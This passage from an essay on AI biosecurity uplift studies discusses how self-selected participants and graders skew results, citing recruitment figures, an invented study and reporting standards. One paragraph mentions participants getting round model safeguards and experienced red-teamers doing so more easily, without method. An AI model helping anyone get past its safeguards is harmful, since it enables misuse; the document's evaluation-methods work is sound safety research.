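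Bonuses for good work can increase effort, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests them because real attackers are often highly motivated. They suit harmless laboratory tasks better than attack plans, because a bonus for the most workable plan would reward the part of the job that troubles some planners. Payment may also attract people who approach an experiment in an unusual way because they want the money, according to Romero-Severson and colleagues.

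### Whether losing uneasy people makes a study more realistic

A developer might reply that self-selection does no harm, because real attackers have no scruples about planning attacks and a sample with fewer uneasy experts may resemble them more closely. This argument has some merit. If attackers gained as much from the model as the at-ease experts in the invented study, the relevant uplift would be 0.8, and the sample's 0.76 would be a better estimate than the 0.64 for all experts.

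Whether attackers would gain that much depends on why the uneasy experts gain less. If they gain less because they know more, a ruthless attacker with the same knowledge would also gain only 0.4. Scruples and skill are separate traits, but an organiser who loses the experts with the strongest scruples may also lose the most skilled ones.

The experts who stay are not much like attackers either. Many accept because they think the study serves the public, and they work for an agreed number of hours, whereas an attacker wants to hurt the public and may persist for months. STREAM points out that researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they have to make assumptions about which characteristics participants should share with them. Being comfortable with a paper exercise is one possible characteristic, but technical knowledge, patience and experience with AI may matter more. Mouton and colleagues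 acknowledge that their teams might have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers accurately.

The argument is even weaker for people who decline to protect their reputations. A postdoctoral researcher who fears a hostile supervisor may have no moral objection to the work. When such people decline, the remaining participants are older and have more job security on average, but they are not more ruthless.

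It fails completely for graders, whose role is to provide expert judgement, not to resemble attackers. Gupta and colleagues' results show how much the choice of graders can matter. For biological plans made with the model's help, scientists put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while specialists in terrorism, intelligence and law enforcement put it at about 20%. The researchers' rule was to use the lower average, so the plans fell below the 4% threshold for concern. A panel of only the security specialists would have put them well above it.

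That disagreement was between professions, and there is no sign that unease caused it. Uneasy graders might notice dangers that others have grown used to, or they might exaggerate the dangers. An organiser who has lost most of the uneasy graders cannot tell which. Agreement among the remaining graders is then less reassuring, because the people most likely to disagree may have declined the invitation.

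Organisers who want to argue that their sample is realistic should make that argument before recruiting, and should specify the kind of attacker the sample is meant to represent. Once they know who has accepted, they can find a reason to call almost any sample realistic.

### Recruitment in published studies

Gupta and colleagues give unusually detailed recruitment figures. They invited over 7,000 people to write plans, reaching them through professors and other experts, university mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 people registered (roughly 29% of those invited), and 527 produced plans that the study could use (about 7.5% of those invited).

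Many of the other 92.5% probably never read the message, and others could not spare six hours, so the group should not be treated as people with moral objections. The researchers checked every registrant by hand and excluded those with too much or too little relevant education. For chemistry, that meant anyone who had finished a chemistry degree and anyone who had never passed a college course in the subject. Some registrants may not have turned up. Gupta and colleagues do not say why people declined or dropped out. They also do not quote the invitation, so it is unclear when people learned that they would be writing attack plans.

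The figures also leave out the experts. Gupta and colleagues found their 67 graders through a similar network, but they do not report how many people they approached. Experts have the most to lose professionally, yet even for this large study we can't tell how many refused.

OpenAI describes its student group as "likely not fully representative" of undergraduates. The students had a median age of 25 and more education and experience than the company expected, which it attributes to how it recruited them. OpenAI declines to draw strong conclusions about students in general or to compare its students with the study's experts. The background check and confidentiality agreement may have further narrowed both groups by deterring people who worry about being associated with weapons research. OpenAI does not report how many people it turned away or how many declined.

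Some organisers recruit people who already work for them or for a partner. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited all ten participants from the staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. The researchers asked them to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. After two attempts, four of the five participants with an AI model had succeeded, compared with three of the five without one. In a group of five, one unusual person changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

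Los Alamos also designs nuclear weapons, so its employees have already accepted an employer that some scientists would refuse to work for. Their willingness to take part is weak evidence of how other people would respond to an invitation. Romero-Severson and colleagues think that a truly representative sample is "probably impossible" for this kind of study, and recommend recording as much about each participant as the ethics board allows. They would welcome a varied group because they want to learn how different people use AI, but recognise that it would have to be much larger.

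Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Some participants were expert red-teamers, and some had experience evaluating models or writing prompts for them. Most of those who did the written tasks were on-site staff paid by the hour.

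This matters for one of the study's most striking results, that 89.6% of participants with AI models gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. People who have practised getting round safeguards may find it easier than ordinary novices do. Employees who already do such work are also less likely than outsiders to be uneasy about asking dangerous questions. The finding may still be right, but the researchers would need to report it separately for participants with and without this experience to show how far it depends on who took part.

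Mouton and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the choice of people can matter more than the model. They gave the same model and the same scenario to three teams with different backgrounds:

| Team | Viability of the plan, from 1 to 9 |
|---|---|
| Operational experience, but little knowledge of biology or AI | 1.25 |
| The study's standard mix of strategy, biology and AI | 3.24 |
| Expertise in AI, but no background in biology or operations | 5.24 |

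The best and worst plans were four points apart, while the main teams with and without a model differed by 0.22 points. The AI specialists wrote the study's highest-scoring plan. Mouton and colleagues attribute its biological quality mainly to diligent reading of the scientific literature, so the specialists' skill with AI does not seem to explain the score.

Part of the AI specialists' lead may come from how their plan was scored. They finished late, so only four experts graded their plan, and those experts did not hold the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by an average of more than half a point. Even if the AI specialists had lost a full point, they would have kept a clear lead over the other two teams. Recruiting three diligent people instead of three indifferent ones may therefore change a result more than switching models does. Moral and reputational burdens affect which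 of those people are available.

### What to record and report

An organiser can easily collect most of the information needed before sending invitations, but it is hard to reconstruct later. This includes each invitee's field, career stage and country, and whether they have published on biosecurity, all of which is usually public. Comparing those who accept with the full list then shows which kinds of people are missing, without asking anyone why they declined.

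Asking people why they refused requires more tact, because they should be able to decline without explaining themselves. The invitation can link to a one-minute anonymous form that goes to somebody outside the study. The form should list practical reasons (time, pay, the employer's rules) alongside an objection to planning attacks, an objection to the sponsor, fear of distress, and worry about what colleagues would think. Many people will ignore the form, and others will tick "no time" to be polite, so the organiser should treat the reported number of moral and reputational refusals as a minimum.

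An organiser can learn more by varying the invitation at random, as Carnahan and McFarland did, provided both versions are true. One version might let experts tell anyone they took part, while the other lets them tell only their employer. A difference in who accepts would show how much concern about reputation affects the decision. With 40 invitations, the difference would have to be very large to be distinguishable from chance, so several organisers would need to run the same comparison and pool their results.

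The organiser can also work out how different the missing people would have to be to change the study's conclusion. In the invented study, 20 of 100 experts take part and show an uplift of 0.76. If the 80 who declined would have shown an average uplift of *x*, the figure for all 100 is:

0.2 × 0.76 + 0.8 × *x*

Suppose the developer has promised to act if uplift reaches 0.5. The sample's result supports action, and the result for all the experts would too, unless the 80 who declined would have averaged less than about 0.44. Readers can judge whether that is likely. The calculation doesn't require information about any individual who declined, but it assumes that the participants tried their best.

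STREAM is a good starting point for the published report. Its first version covers automated tests of AI models, some of which compare a model's answers with those of human experts. For these comparisons, it asks developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them, and to disclose anything about recruitment that probably biased the sample. It also asks about payment and signs of poor motivation. Preliminary guidance on uplift studies adds that researchers should explain what kind of participants they wanted and, if they recruited whoever was convenient, explore how this may have affected the results.

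A developer could follow all of this without telling readers how many people refused. STREAM refers researchers to CONSORT, the reporting guidelines for medical trials, which cover much of this missing information. They include a diagram showing how many people the researchers considered, how many were ineligible or declined, and how many left after assignment. An attack-planning study should publish the same numbers, separately for planners and graders, and add the reasons for refusal.

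The Harbour Institute might write:

> We invited 40 microbiologists by name. Twelve took part, 11 declined, 16 did not reply and one was ineligible. Seven of those who declined gave a reason anonymously. Three lacked time, two feared their employer's reaction, one objected to anyone writing attack plans, and one objected to the company. Fourteen of the 40 had published on biosecurity, including eight of our 12 graders. Before they saw any plans, nine graders told us they felt at ease with the work and three said they felt uneasy. The uneasy graders gave higher scores on average, but three people are too few to draw a conclusion. Eleven graders rated their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher, and nobody withdrew.

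A reader can calculate from this paragraph that biosecurity authors made up 35% of the people invited but 67% of the graders. The institute should also report whether the eight biosecurity authors scored the plans differently from the other four graders. If the reasons for refusal could identify people, the institute can give those reasons to an independent body that confirms in the report that it has seen them, as STREAM allows for other sensitive details.
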